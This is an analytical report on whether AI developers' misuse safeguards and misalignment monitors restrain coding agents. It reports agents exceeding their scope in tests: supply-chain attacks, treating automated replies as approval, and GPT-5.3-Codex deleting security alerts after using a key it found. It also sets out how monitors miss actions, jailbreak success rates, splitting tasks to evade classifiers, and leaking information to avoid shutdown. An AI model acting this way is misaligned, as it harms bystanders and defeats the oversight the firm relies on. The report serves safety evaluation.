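AISI then built a simulation of this kind of incident and tested Astra in it. The agent faced a difficult cybersecurity challenge, earlier attempts had failed, and internet access appeared to be on by accident. Other models simulated all the tools, so the agent couldn't reach any real system. AISI found that Astra conducted unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which target software that other people rely on, more often than OpenAI's earlier models did.

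Astra's system card includes a separate comparison from AISI. Astra went after outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't specify whether the internet was in bounds, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly.

We would expect a thirtyfold drop from clearer instructions if the agent were overeager and assumed that anything not forbidden was allowed. Clearer instructions are also easy to give, and the firm should certainly tell its agent which systems are off limits. But the drop is poor evidence against a hidden adversary, which would also obey a clear rule if breaking the rule might expose it.

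The result is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own test with the off-limits system. Both tests gave the model a very hard cybersecurity problem and a forbidden way round it. Astra never attacked the off-limits system in OpenAI's test, while Sol often did, but Astra behaved worse than Sol in AISI's. The tests differ in many details, and AISI doesn't yet know how far Astra's frequent suspicion that it was in a simulation affected its behaviour. Even so, a firm that had seen only OpenAI's result would have wrongly expected Astra to behave better than Sol in AISI's test.

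In a subset of runs that were especially likely to go wrong, Astra mentioned the scope of the task in its reasoning every time but often exceeded it, so it wasn't simply overlooking the limits. It tried to ask the user's permission for certain actions in 81% of cases. In 27%, it went ahead after receiving only automated messages, sometimes after recognising them as automated. The firm should therefore ensure that an automatic reply can't count as approval.

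### Harm in ordinary use

None of these incidents happened at a customer's business. They happened in tests that were very different from ordinary work such as fixing a login bug. The agents had been told to attack something, the developers' cyber classifiers were off, and some of the tasks were nearly or completely impossible. AISI says there is no clear indication of similar activity outside testing, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely when nobody has asked Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

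There is much less evidence of released agents causing harm at the organisations that use them. In the Australian gym case, an AI assistant removed another customer from a waiting list while doing an everyday errand, and nobody had switched off its safeguards for a test. The case shows that overreach can hurt a bystander in ordinary use, but a single minor incident is not enough to tell how often this happens or how much harm it could do.

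The lack of worse reported cases is only mildly reassuring. Anthropic had complete transcripts and strong reasons to search them, yet it missed one of its four incidents in its first search. A firm that keeps few logs could easily attribute a deleted file or an odd login to human error. Firms also have little reason to publicise the incidents they do find.

### Evidence that would settle the question

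Developers could supply most of the missing evidence on overreach by publishing how often their released agents take unauthorised actions in real deployments, broken down by the type of task and the access the agent had. OpenAI is well placed to do this because it already monitors Astra's external use of tools for misalignment.

A single customer usually can't run enough tasks to show that serious overreach is rare. To show with 95% confidence that it happens in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks, the customer would need about 30,000 tasks without a single case. At 500 tasks a week, that takes more than a year, and the developer will probably have replaced the model by then.

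Counting more incidents won't settle whether a model is adversarial. Experiments can help if overeager and adversarial agents would behave differently. For example, researchers could replay an incident but give the agent an easy, legitimate way to finish its task. An overeager agent should then stop trying the forbidden route. If the agent kept seeking access that the task no longer required, and hid this from the people supervising it, that would be strong evidence that it had an aim of its own. One well-documented case like that could show that a particular model was adversarial, but even many replays without such behaviour couldn't prove that it wasn't.

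Outside investigators can at least check that the developer isn't selecting only favorable cases. Anthropic has given METR an initial eight weeks to investigate its incidents, with access to staff and to transcripts from beyond the periods when the incidents occurred.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that developers should rely less on tests before release and more on gradual deployment with live monitoring. Anthropic had put Mythos Preview, an earlier model, through a 24-hour alignment review before using it more widely inside the company as an agent, yet the most concerning behaviour appeared only during that later use. The institute is probably right that real use reveals things a short test can't. But once a model is on sale, the real use is by customers, and the developer may first learn about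 a problem with a new agent after it occurs at a firm that adopted it early.

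## Whether misuse safeguards also restrain the model

The software firm's coding agent comes with misuse safeguards. If they also restrained the agent itself, the firm could build much less protection of its own. They restrain it in some cases, mainly when it does something that would look like a crime if a person had asked for it. They help much less when the harmful step looks like ordinary work.

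### How a safeguard works and what it looks for

A misuse classifier works without the agent's cooperation, so in that respect it is as useful against a hostile model as against a hostile user. But developers train these classifiers to detect listed kinds of harm, and an agent's unauthorised act may not fall under any of them.

OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it released in February 2026, show the difference. OpenAI's monitor reads the user's prompts and the agent's tool calls and output. A fast classifier first flags material about cybersecurity, and OpenAI set it to catch at least 90% of such material. A slower model then sorts the flagged material, mainly into low-risk dual use, high-risk dual use and harmful actions. Dual-use help is help that both attackers and defenders want. Harmful actions include malware, credential theft and destruction, but OpenAI counts only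 actions against third parties' systems.

The fast classifier and the slower model could both work as OpenAI designed them and still let the agent delete the firm's customer database. Deleting a database is routine administration, so the classifier may never pass the command to the slower model. Even if it did, the slower model would have no obvious category for the deletion, because the database belongs to the firm and not to a third party.

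Developers can use the same detection methods to look for misuse by users and misalignment in the model. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added detectors that monitor the model's internal activity for signs of cyber abuse. The misalignment monitoring that OpenAI described in August 2026 starts with the same kind of detector, but looks for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum also writes that detection methods can work against both misuse and misalignment. However, a classifier trained to detect one won't necessarily detect the other.

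Misuse classifiers catch some things by accident, because developers often prefer false alarms to missed attacks. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, OpenAI's slower model caught 88.8% of the dangerous responses, but only 24.1% of the responses it flagged were dangerous. A classifier that flags so broadly may well stop an attack that an agent starts without being asked, provided the attack looks like cybersecurity work.

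### Four events at the firm

Four things could go wrong. An employee could ask the agent for malware. A web page the agent reads could contain an instruction to send the database password to an outsider. The agent could delete customer records because they are preventing a task from finishing. It could also hide a flaw in the login code. The entries below are judgements based on what each safeguard looks for, not test results.

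| Release safeguard | Employee asks for malware | Web page plants instructions | Agent deletes data to finish a task | Agent hides a flaw in code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | Forbids the request | Is unlikely to deter the outsider | Gives the firm a reason to supervise the agent | Gives the firm a reason to supervise the agent |
| Trained refusals | Probably stop it | Help if the model recognises the instruction as harmful | Have no harmful request to refuse | Have no harmful request to refuse |
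| Misuse classifier | Probably catches it | May catch it, because it resembles credential theft | Probably misses it | Probably misses it |
| Account review and bans | Can find and close the account | Could penalise the firm but not the outsider | Could penalise only the firm | Could penalise only the firm |
| Vetted access | Can keep the strongest cyber abilities from the employee | No help | No help | No help |

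Every safeguard offers some protection against the employee, although none is certain to work. UK AISI found a single-message jailbreak for GPT-5.3-Codex in about 10 hours. With up to 200 tries at each forbidden request, the jailbreak succeeded on about 78% of the requests.

Whether a misuse safeguard detects an attack through a web page depends largely on what the outsider wants the agent to do. Sending a password to an unfamiliar address looks like theft, and a monitor that reads tool calls has a fair chance of detecting it. But if the outsider used the page to make the agent approve a pending release, a misuse classifier would probably label that an ordinary approval.

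The model's best built-in protection against the deletion is training unrelated to misuse. OpenAI found that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered edits the user had made while the model was working. So when training GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI had a simulated user make conflicting edits and rewarded the model for leaving them alone. It also instructed the model in one version of the product to clear up such conflicts with the user first. These measures should prevent some accidents, but they rely on the model itself.

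Nearly everything in the table would miss the hidden flaw, but some simple tools not listed there could help. The Frontier Model Forum describes one, Meta's CodeShield, which scans code for known weaknesses such as poor cryptography. It would catch a clumsy flaw regardless of the agent's motives, but an agent that understood security well could probably write a flaw that matched no known pattern.

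Account enforcement can even leave the firm worse off. OpenAI gives strikes to accounts whose activity its monitor flags, and an account with enough strikes can lose access to advanced capabilities. If the firm's agent attacked somebody unprompted, the firm would get the strike. OpenAI lets business customers with many end users label each user's traffic so that it can penalise the right person. The label identifies the user, but it can't show whether the attack was the user's idea or the agent's.

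### The case for overlap

OpenAI writes in its Preparedness Framework that safeguards against malicious users "may" complement safeguards against a misaligned model. It names robustness and usage monitoring, two of its three claims about malicious users, because they can limit how a misaligned model uses its own capabilities or another model's. It leaves out the third, trust-based access, which concerns only the customer.

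Suppose the firm's agent decided to attack a supplier and prompted a second model to write the malware. The second model might refuse, as it would refuse a person. If the agent wrote the malware itself, a classifier could flag the output whether or not a person had requested it.

The case that misuse safeguards also restrain the model is strongest for the worst harms. An agent trying to take down a hospital or a power company would have to find weaknesses, exploit them and steal credentials, which are the actions OpenAI's classifiers look for. The overlap between human misuse and the model's own harmful actions is therefore probably large for the harms that the Preparedness Framework covers, at least in cybersecurity. It is much smaller for the incidents OpenAI is more likely to face, such as an agent deleting a database or using someone else's password.

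OpenAI sends some flagged, high-risk requests to a less capable model, a response that also suits both misuse by users and misbehavior by the model. AI control researchers would similarly hand a suspicious action to a more trusted model. OpenAI chooses the substitute because it is weaker, not because it is trustworthy, but a model that can't carry out an attack is still a reasonable replacement for one that might.

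However, a capable model could learn the same tricks as a capable user. OpenAI lists among its remaining risks that someone might split a forbidden campaign into many steps that each look low-risk, and calls this risk under-studied. A hostile agent would be well placed to do this because it plans and writes the steps itself.

OpenAI's own testers also got past the slower model. In one campaign, they spent 1,375 hours and found six jailbreaks that worked on all six test requests. In another, they spent 2,151 hours and found 132 confirmed cases that the monitor should have blocked but didn't. More skilled groups broke through faster. OpenAI reasonably takes the hours as a sign that people find the monitor hard to evade, and the monitor is only one of its layers of safeguards. But the hours are a poor guide to what a model could do, since a model can try thousands of variations without tiring.

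### OpenAI's retrospective test

The most direct claim that misuse safeguards also restrain the model concerns the Hugging Face breach. In its September post on Astra, OpenAI writes that, "based on retrospective testing", it believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the breach. The post doesn't explain how OpenAI ran the test or give any figures.

The claim is plausible. The agents were breaking into real systems, which is what misuse classifiers look for, and OpenAI had switched those classifiers off. If OpenAI ran the agents' recorded actions through the classifiers and they flagged the attack early, that would be good evidence that a misuse safeguard can stop an attack that no user requested. Safeguards built against misuse by users would presumably deserve much of the credit, since OpenAI announced misalignment monitoring for its public products only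 later, with Astra.

But the safeguards could have prevented the breach by blocking the test itself, which wouldn't help the firm. OpenAI had told the agents to develop exploits, and on a public product the classifiers might have blocked that assignment before any agent had a reason to leave the test environment. The firm's agent starts from a harmless request to fix a login bug, so a classifier has no such early chance to stop it.

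A replay of old records also can't show what an agent would have done after a block. In one OpenAI hacking exercise, GPT-5.3-Codex set off so many alerts that the system stopped it from finishing. It then found a key in a log, used it to get into the alert system, and deleted the alerts. After OpenAI closed this gap, the model kept trying similar things without success. The episode suggests that a capable agent may try to get around a block, though it isn't evidence of disobedience, because OpenAI had told the model to hack.

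The test also covers only one known incident, so it can't show how many other unauthorised acts the safeguards would miss or how much legitimate work they would block. OpenAI could make the result much more useful by publishing which safeguard was triggered, at what step, and whether it would still have been triggered if the agents' assigned task had been harmless.

### One adjustment for both problems

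A developer could also try to change the model so that it both resists bad users and behaves better on its own. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional Adapters*, tested such a method in September. They started from the constitution Anthropic wrote for Claude, which sets out the values Claude should have.

Lowet and Kurzeja had Claude Opus 5 write about 18,000 stories and advice conversations in which an AI behaves as the constitution asks. They also had it write a matching set based on a handbook about careful work, which contained nothing about values. They used each set to train a small add-on for another model, then subtracted the handbook add-on from the constitution add-on. The subtraction should remove what the two sets share, such as format and tone, and leave the values. The model's weights change from W to W + α(C − K), where C and K are the changes learned from the constitution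 and the handbook, and α scales the difference. In another version, they adjusted the model's internal activity instead of its weights.

None of the training documents contained a jailbreak or a harmful request, but the combined add-ons raised the model's success rate in resisting multi-message jailbreaks by about 30 percentage points over the unprotected model. The constitution add-on alone raised it by about 15 points. The combined version was also more than three times as effective as "refusal steering", an older method that pushes the model's internal activity in the direction associated with refusing.

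The add-ons reduced misalignment as well. In one test, the model had simulated access to email and could leak embarrassing information to reach its goal or avoid shutdown. The add-ons eliminated almost all of the leaks. They also improved average scores on tests of five other kinds of misaligned behaviour.

The refusal steering result matters most for the overlap because the steering is derived purely from comparing harmful requests with harmless ones, which makes it a very clear example of a misuse safeguard. It still improved the scores on those five behaviours, which surprised Lowet and Kurzeja. This is good evidence that training a model to refuse can have some effect on what it does unprompted. However, refusal steering did worse than the add-ons in the email test, which is closer to the firm's situation.

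Written instructions to the model did little against misalignment in the first set of tests, though they helped more in the email test. They also became less effective against jailbreaks as the conversation grew longer. When Lowet and Kurzeja put enough unrelated text between the instructions and the attack, the model did worse than with no instructions. The firm should still tell its agent what is off limits, but it shouldn't count on the agent following a rule it read many hours earlier.

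At the strength that worked well, the add-ons raised the model's refusal rate on harmless requests by 10 to 18 percentage points. They also made the model worse at coding and using tools, which a coding agent needs, while its general knowledge and mathematics stayed about the same. A developer could turn the strength up only for conversations that look suspicious, which seems more promising than applying it everywhere.

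Lowet and Kurzeja tested models of up to 8 billion parameters, which are small by commercial standards. Most of the effects were somewhat smaller in the other models than in the one they studied most closely. Lowet and Kurzeja also acknowledge that models may recognise such tests and that the tests may miss what happens in real use. The method changes the model itself, so it makes misbehaviour less likely but gives the firm no independent check.

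### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

Months before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's critics argued that the company was relying on misuse safeguards where its own rules also required protection against the model itself.

When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, chief executive Sam Altman announced that it was the company's first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI applied the rating as a precaution. It had no definitive proof that the model was that capable, but couldn't rule it out because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's hacking benchmarks.

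OpenAI described the misuse safeguards for that rating in detail. The framework requires misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use, but OpenAI described only work in progress on these and argued that the requirement did not yet apply.

The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking its commitments. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) explains that doing so could also be illegal. SB 53, a California law in effect since January, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and keep to it, and forbids misleading statements about compliance. Penalties could run into millions of dollars.

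OpenAI replied that the misalignment safeguards were necessary only when high cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy and so didn't need the safeguards. OpenAI also conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and promised to clarify it in later versions.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, didn't find the wording ambiguous, and the framework's text mostly supports him. The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the column that describes the danger, but the column that lists the required safeguards contains no such condition. OpenAI's reading partly fits the rule's purpose, because a model that can't work alone for long is less likely to get around the company's internal controls. That reading would have been much more convincing if OpenAI had published it before relying on it to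 release a model.

The evidence about the model's autonomy was mixed. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test of long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes and the judgement of its internal experts. In OpenAI's favour, the security company Irregular found that the model solved none of the challenges in a benchmark of multi-stage cyber operations. In other exercises it sometimes gave up or asked for hints, and Irregular had to restart it.

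However, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, saw the model still producing new findings after tens of hours of work. OpenAI wrote that the hacking exercises suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. This evidence does not prove that the model met OpenAI's definition, but it makes it hard to defend a confident claim that it did not.

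On tasks where Apollo Research told OpenAI's models to sabotage another AI model, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.75 for GPT-5.2. Apollo noted that such gains may reduce confidence in arguments that a model is safe because it lacks the ability to do harm. The tasks were short and ran in a sandbox. Apollo also found that GPT-5.3-Codex rarely deceived anyone covertly without being told to.

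OpenAI did have some protection. It had monitored internal use of Codex for about five months and thought the results suggested a low tendency towards misalignment. But it reviewed actions after they happened, and it acknowledged that the monitoring couldn't prevent harm in the way a formal case for the safeguards would require. So if the Midas Project was right about the rule, OpenAI had not met it by its own account.

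The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the possible violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little.

A win for the Midas Project would not have directly protected the software firm. The disputed rule covers OpenAI's internal use, and a customer running GPT-5.3-Codex would have received much the same misuse safeguards however the rule was read.

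The argument returned in July, after the Hugging Face breach. Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already crossed its own red lines* that the agents had worked independently for days. Johnston said the model that broke into Hugging Face clearly had long-range autonomy, "so where are the safeguards now". The agents ran on later models, so their autonomy doesn't settle the February dispute. But it does mean that OpenAI's earlier excuse no longer applies to those later models, because OpenAI had also rated GPT-5.6 High for cybersecurity.

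Calvin and Johnston went further and suggested that the agents had reached the Critical level, at which the framework requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified suitable safeguards. Johnston acknowledged some doubt, because the threshold refers to exploits "of all severity levels" and it was unclear whether the ones in the breach qualified. OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's questions about the threshold but promised a technical report.

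### What changed with Astra

With Astra, OpenAI extended protection against the model to the public product. OpenAI wrote on 1 September 2026 that it had to cover two routes to severe cyber harm: a malicious person using the model, and the model itself taking unauthorised actions. It said the second route applied to external deployment as well as internal development, whereas the February dispute had been about internal use only.

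OpenAI then added misalignment monitoring to all external use of Astra that involves tools. Classifiers check the model's reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour, and can stop the activity automatically. Unlike the misuse safeguards, they can flag an action even if it isn't malware or theft from a third party. Of the four events at the firm, the monitoring should help most with the deleted data, and it may help with the planted instructions. A well-hidden flaw in the login code would still be hard to detect, because editing that code is part of the agent's job.

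In ChatGPT or Codex, the monitor may pause the task and ask the user to review the action. In OpenAI's programming interface, which businesses use to build models into their own software, the monitor stops the task outright. An engineer using Codex can therefore let a legitimate task continue if the monitor has misjudged it, but can also approve a dangerous one in a hurry. A firm that uses the programming interface avoids the risk of hasty approval, but needs its own plan for tasks that stop halfway.

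OpenAI warns that the safeguards will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks that have little to do with cybersecurity. It announced the monitoring without giving a miss rate or a false-alarm rate, so customers can't tell how much protection they get in return for the interruptions. OpenAI hopes future models will be aligned well enough never to trigger the monitoring.

OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, so the firm shouldn't treat a lack of alarms as proof that nothing is wrong.

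### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic has published error rates for a monitor, though they come from a narrower product, its coding agent Claude Code. On its most cautious settings, Claude Code asks for approval before every file change and command, which makes long tasks tedious, so some users turned the checks off altogether. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced an intermediate option, in which a classifier checks tool calls for potentially destructive actions, such as deleting files in bulk, before they run.

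Anthropic's reasons for building auto mode had little to do with hostile users. Its internal log of agent misbehaviour includes cases of agents deleting code branches after misreading an instruction, uploading an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and trying to alter a live database. Anthropic attributes all of these to overeagerness. According to the notes on samsen-knowledge, auto mode is also meant to handle honest mistakes, prompt injection and misaligned models.

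The rules therefore differ from those of a misuse classifier. gu-log (2026) lists more than 20 default rules against actions such as destroying data, weakening security, bypassing review and crossing "trust boundaries". By default, only the current code repository is inside the boundary. An agent that used a manager's password to approve a release would break at least one of these rules, even if the request it was carrying out was harmless.

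The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's reasoning, so a bad excuse in that reasoning can't affect its decision. This looks like a good choice given the Mythos 5 incident, where monitors that read the model's reasoning treated its mistaken belief that the environment was simulated as true. But the classifier also misses any useful evidence in the reasoning.

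Auto mode allows edits to project files without running the classifier, because people can undo them with the project's version history. That is sensible for accidents, but it also means an agent could write a hidden flaw into the login code unchecked.

| Test of auto mode | Size | Unauthorised actions missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real tool calls inside Anthropic | 10,000 calls | Not measured | 0.4% |
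| Real overeager actions | 52 actions | 17% | Not measured |
| Invented attempts to send data out | 1,000 cases | 5.7% | Not measured |
| Outside test with ambiguous instructions | 253 actions | 81.0% | 19.8% |

The first three rows are Anthropic's results, as gu-log and BestHub's *What Problem Does Claude Code’s Auto Mode Actually Solve?* report them. Auto mode checks actions in two stages. The first is quick and cautious, and would have flagged 8.5% of the harmless calls on its own. The second rechecks flagged calls more carefully, which cut false alarms to 0.4%. It also dismissed some real problems, which raised the share of missed data leaks from 1.8% to 5.7%.

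If the firm's agents took 20,000 actions a day, a false-alarm rate of 0.4% would mean about 80 false alarms daily. If two of the 20,000 actions were unauthorised, the classifier would catch about 1.7 of them on average. That is useful protection against accidents, but the 17% miss rate comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

The last row comes from BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, which describes a test with 128 scenarios. The testers took four routine jobs, such as clearing out old branches or restarting a service, and varied how specific the instructions were, how much damage a mistake could do and how risky the task was. They put things the agent was allowed to touch next to things it wasn't. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out the tasks, a Claude Opus model judged its actions, and people checked those judgements.

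The 81% miss rate is compatible with Anthropic's 17%, because the testers deliberately looked for cases near the boundary. The gap shows how much the result depends on the cases. Some of the misses occurred because many actions never reached the classifier, but it also missed 70.3% of the unauthorised actions that did. The classifier can correctly classify deleting a branch as risky, but if the engineer wrote only "clean up the old branches", it may be unable to determine which ones she meant.

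Neither set of figures measures an adversarial model, which might get past the classifier more often.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, auto mode was the default on most of the company's subscription plans in August 2026. Customers using its Enterprise plan, its API or outside cloud platforms still had to switch it on, but Anthropic planned to make it the default for them too.

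Google has published less that would help the firm. It too watches at least one public agent, Gemini Spark, for more than misuse by its user, using a live monitor. The Frontier Model Forum also describes ShieldGemma, a family of Google classifiers that predict specific types of harm. These are closer to ordinary misuse classifiers and are unlikely to notice an agent using a borrowed password.

As of early December 2026, no miss rate or false-alarm rate was known for the Gemini Spark monitor, so a firm choosing between the three companies' agents would have to run its own comparison. It could repeat the outside test of auto mode on its own repositories, using typical instructions from its engineers, and count how often each agent touched something it shouldn't have and how often anything stopped it.

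## Which safeguards reach a company that deploys a public agent

The software firm can get the same model in several ways, and its protections depend partly on which it picks. If it subscribes to OpenAI's Codex, it gets a sandbox and a monitor that can pause the agent. If it builds its own agent on the same model, it has to supply most of the sandbox itself, and it may also lose the monitor if its engineers choose an older interface.

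### Five ways to get a model

A developer's own agent product, such as Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code, comes ready to use. A firm that uses an API (the programming interface) writes its own software around the model, including the part that carries out the agent's commands. Cloud platforms such as Amazon Bedrock sell access to other companies' models. Some customers can arrange zero data retention for some products, which means the developer doesn't keep their prompts or the model's responses. Some developers also publish a model's weights, which a firm can download and run on its own servers.

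The first four columns of the table describe OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude models. The last column applies to any downloadable model. "Not stated" means that the two developers' documentation of these safeguards does not cover the point.

| | Developer's own agent | API | Cloud platform | Zero data retention | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained behaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but further training can weaken it |
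| Misuse classifiers | Yes | Yes | Yes for Anthropic's most capable models | Yes | None |
| Account enforcement | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
| Misalignment monitoring | Astra: yes. Claude Code: auto mode | Astra: depends on the interface. Claude: not stated | Astra: not stated. Claude Code: auto mode, if switched on | Astra: yes, with less explanation. Claude: not stated | None |
| Sandbox | Codex: on by default | Only for tools in OpenAI's hosted containers | Depends on the agent software | Same as without it | None |
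| Action logs | Codex: export off by default | OpenAI keeps prompts and responses for up to 30 days | 30 days for Anthropic's most capable models | The firm must keep its own | The firm must keep its own |
| Who can switch protections off | Users or administrators can loosen the sandbox and approvals | The firm loses the monitor if it uses the older interface | Not stated | The developer must approve the arrangement | The firm can remove anything |
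| Who receives alerts | The user, and the firm if it sets this up | The firm, if it sets this up | Not stated, except under Anthropic's new scheme | The firm, and OpenAI in reduced form | Nobody, unless the firm builds a monitor |

Trained behaviour is the only protection in every column, and it is worth the least if the model is adversarial.

Cloud platforms are the hardest to assess because two companies share the work. From 9 June 2026, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* requires prompts and outputs from its "Mythos-class" models to be kept for 30 days on every platform that offers them. The class includes Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, which are Mythos models with extra safeguards. If the firm uses one of them through Amazon Bedrock, the retained data stays with Amazon. If it uses "Claude Platform on AWS", which Amazon also hosts, Anthropic handles the data. The firm could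 easily confuse the two when signing up.

Anthropic says the data retained on Google's platform stays in Google's cloud, but Google Cloud requires customers of these models to share their prompts and responses with Anthropic. Both can be true if Anthropic examines the data inside Google's systems. The firm should ask whether it does before letting an agent read customer records.

By default, Anthropic's staff can't read the retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can read them in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags a possible harm, and a log that the reviewers can't alter records every access.

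### The monitor in OpenAI's API

OpenAI announced in September that it had added misalignment monitoring to all external use of Astra that involves tools. Its instructions for programmers are narrower. According to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, coverage depends on how the firm's software sends its requests:

- OpenAI monitors requests through its newer Responses API, and can block further steps if the software uses one of three methods of carrying a conversation forward. These are keeping the model's reasoning between requests, holding a connection open, and using OpenAI's tool for compressing a long history.
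- If the software uses the Responses API without any of the three, OpenAI still monitors the requests and can send alerts, but it doesn't stop the conversation automatically.
- The monitoring system doesn't cover requests through the older Chat Completions API, although other safety checks still apply.

The three methods matter because OpenAI has to recognise that a new request continues an old conversation before it can block it.

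OpenAI's customer help page *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* gives a third version, listing only the first group of requests as monitored. One of the pages may be out of date. The firm should build on the Responses API with one of the three methods, since that is the only setup on which all of OpenAI's statements agree.

An engineer could easily choose Chat Completions because the firm's software already uses it, and so switch off a safeguard without knowing it existed.

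Even on covered requests, the monitor runs while the agent acts and doesn't approve each action first, so the agent may finish a deletion before the monitor flags it. OpenAI therefore tells customers to keep human approval for consequential actions.

When OpenAI blocks a request, it returns an error with a specific code. The firm's software should then stop sending out the agent's actions and alert a person. It should not automatically retry the request, as many programs do after a failure. Restarting the whole task in a new conversation could be worse, because the new agent might do the same thing again. OpenAI provides no general way to resume a stopped conversation in the API.

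The alerts contain little information. OpenAI sends the firm's server an identification number, which the firm uses to look up the alert. OpenAI's *Retrieve a safety alert* lists four categories: potentially unintended data transfer, data access, destructive activity, and "other". The written reason in OpenAI's example is "Potentially unintended data access", which repeats the category. Under zero data retention, the reason is blank. A firm that builds its own agent therefore learns less from the same monitor than a Codex user, who can usually open a full explanation.

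The alert includes a field that records whether OpenAI "paused" the request. A positive value means only that OpenAI registered a block. The agent may still have been running, and the firm has to check its own systems to find out.

### Keeping the data with the customer

OpenAI normally keeps API customers' prompts and responses for up to 30 days to look for abuse. Customers can apply to have their content left out of these records. If OpenAI approves the application, the customer becomes responsible for ensuring that its users follow OpenAI's policies.

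If OpenAI checks each request and then discards it, a hostile user may go undetected. For example, an employee at the firm might get malware past the checks by splitting it into 30 harmless-looking requests sent over a week. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic first responded to this problem by requiring businesses to accept 30 days of data retention for its strongest models, while OpenAI said it could avoid that.

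OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes the company's answer, Private Safety Processing. The customer stores its own prompts and responses on infrastructure it controls. OpenAI's automated systems look for patterns across related interactions, so they could analyze the employee's 30 requests together. If they find a risk, the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI's staff receive only its category and severity, which they can use to decide whether to act against the account. The customer can investigate with its own records and may share some of them with OpenAI to appeal.

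OpenAI designed this system mainly to find misuse. It also mentions that some risks may appear only over a whole task, such as an agent that keeps acting after someone has told it to stop. But OpenAI hasn't published a list of the patterns the system looks for, so the firm can't tell whether it would look for a borrowed password.

OpenAI can withdraw zero retention from an approved customer for particular models after giving written notice. It may then keep the customer's content in encrypted logs that its staff can't review unless the law requires it. It may instead keep content that its classifiers flag and let people read it to investigate or prevent severe risks. OpenAI also keeps images that may show child sexual abuse, whatever the customer's settings.

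Anthropic has since moved closer to OpenAI's approach. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a scheme in which the customer can keep the monitored data in its own cloud account. Automated systems search a rolling window of traffic and send any flags directly to the customer. The scheme covers Claude Code, Anthropic's API, and Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's platforms, where Anthropic promises equivalent controls. Anthropic charges nothing for the scheme, but the cloud company bills the customer for storage.

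Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer's security team now has to staff the alert queue. A bank already has people trained to review sensitive records, but the software firm may have one engineer on call, and nobody at Anthropic will necessarily look at an alert she misses.

Anthropic names "autonomous misbehavior" as one of the dangers of its strongest models, but the signals it lists for the scheme are attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons capabilities and signs of stolen credentials. Signs of stolen credentials might expose an agent that uses somebody else's password, although Anthropic seems to be thinking of outsiders who have a customer's login details.

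Until the scheme is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero retention. This concession is awkward because Anthropic introduced retention on the grounds that checking each interaction separately isn't enough.

By late November 2026 neither system was fully available. OpenAI had been rolling out Private Safety Processing since September, and Anthropic's scheme was in beta, according to the technology site ixbt (*OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки*, 2026). OpenAI was also testing Private Inference with a small group of companies. Private Inference runs the computation in isolated hardware to protect customers' data while the model is processing it.

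Customer-controlled storage is a weakness if the agent is adversarial. The monitor relies on records in the firm's own cloud account, and the agent may have wide access to that account. If it can edit the records, it could remove evidence before the monitor examines it. The firm should keep these records, like any other logs, in an account that the agent can't use.

### Administrators' controls for Astra

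OpenAI launched a set of controls for businesses with Astra. According to its launch post for business customers, *GPT-6 Astra*, administrators can:

- restrict the agent to approved websites and desktop applications
- manage uploads and downloads
- control browsing history

ChatGPT Work and Codex also have confirmation policies, which can require a person's approval before consequential actions, and they automatically review tool calls that look unsafe or unauthorised. At launch, enterprise customers could use Astra only after an administrator enabled it.

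A list of approved sites should stop the agent from sending out the database password if it follows the planted bug report, and a confirmation policy can make the agent ask before it deletes customer records. Neither would do much about a hidden flaw in the login code.

OpenAI reports that Astra produced unintended outcomes 89% less often than GPT-5.6 Sol on an internal test of difficult business tasks, and 74.7% less often than Claude Fable 5.1. Confirmation and automated review further improved the results for both OpenAI models. The post gives only relative figures, which are hard to use without a starting rate. Astra would fail in 11 of 1,000 tasks if Sol failed in 100, but in only about 1 if Sol failed in 10. A company deploying Astra would probably want more human approvals in the first case.

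OpenAI has used a similar combination in dots, its always-on agents. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a protected workspace for each agent, rules the user can set, and a separate check before the agent acts.

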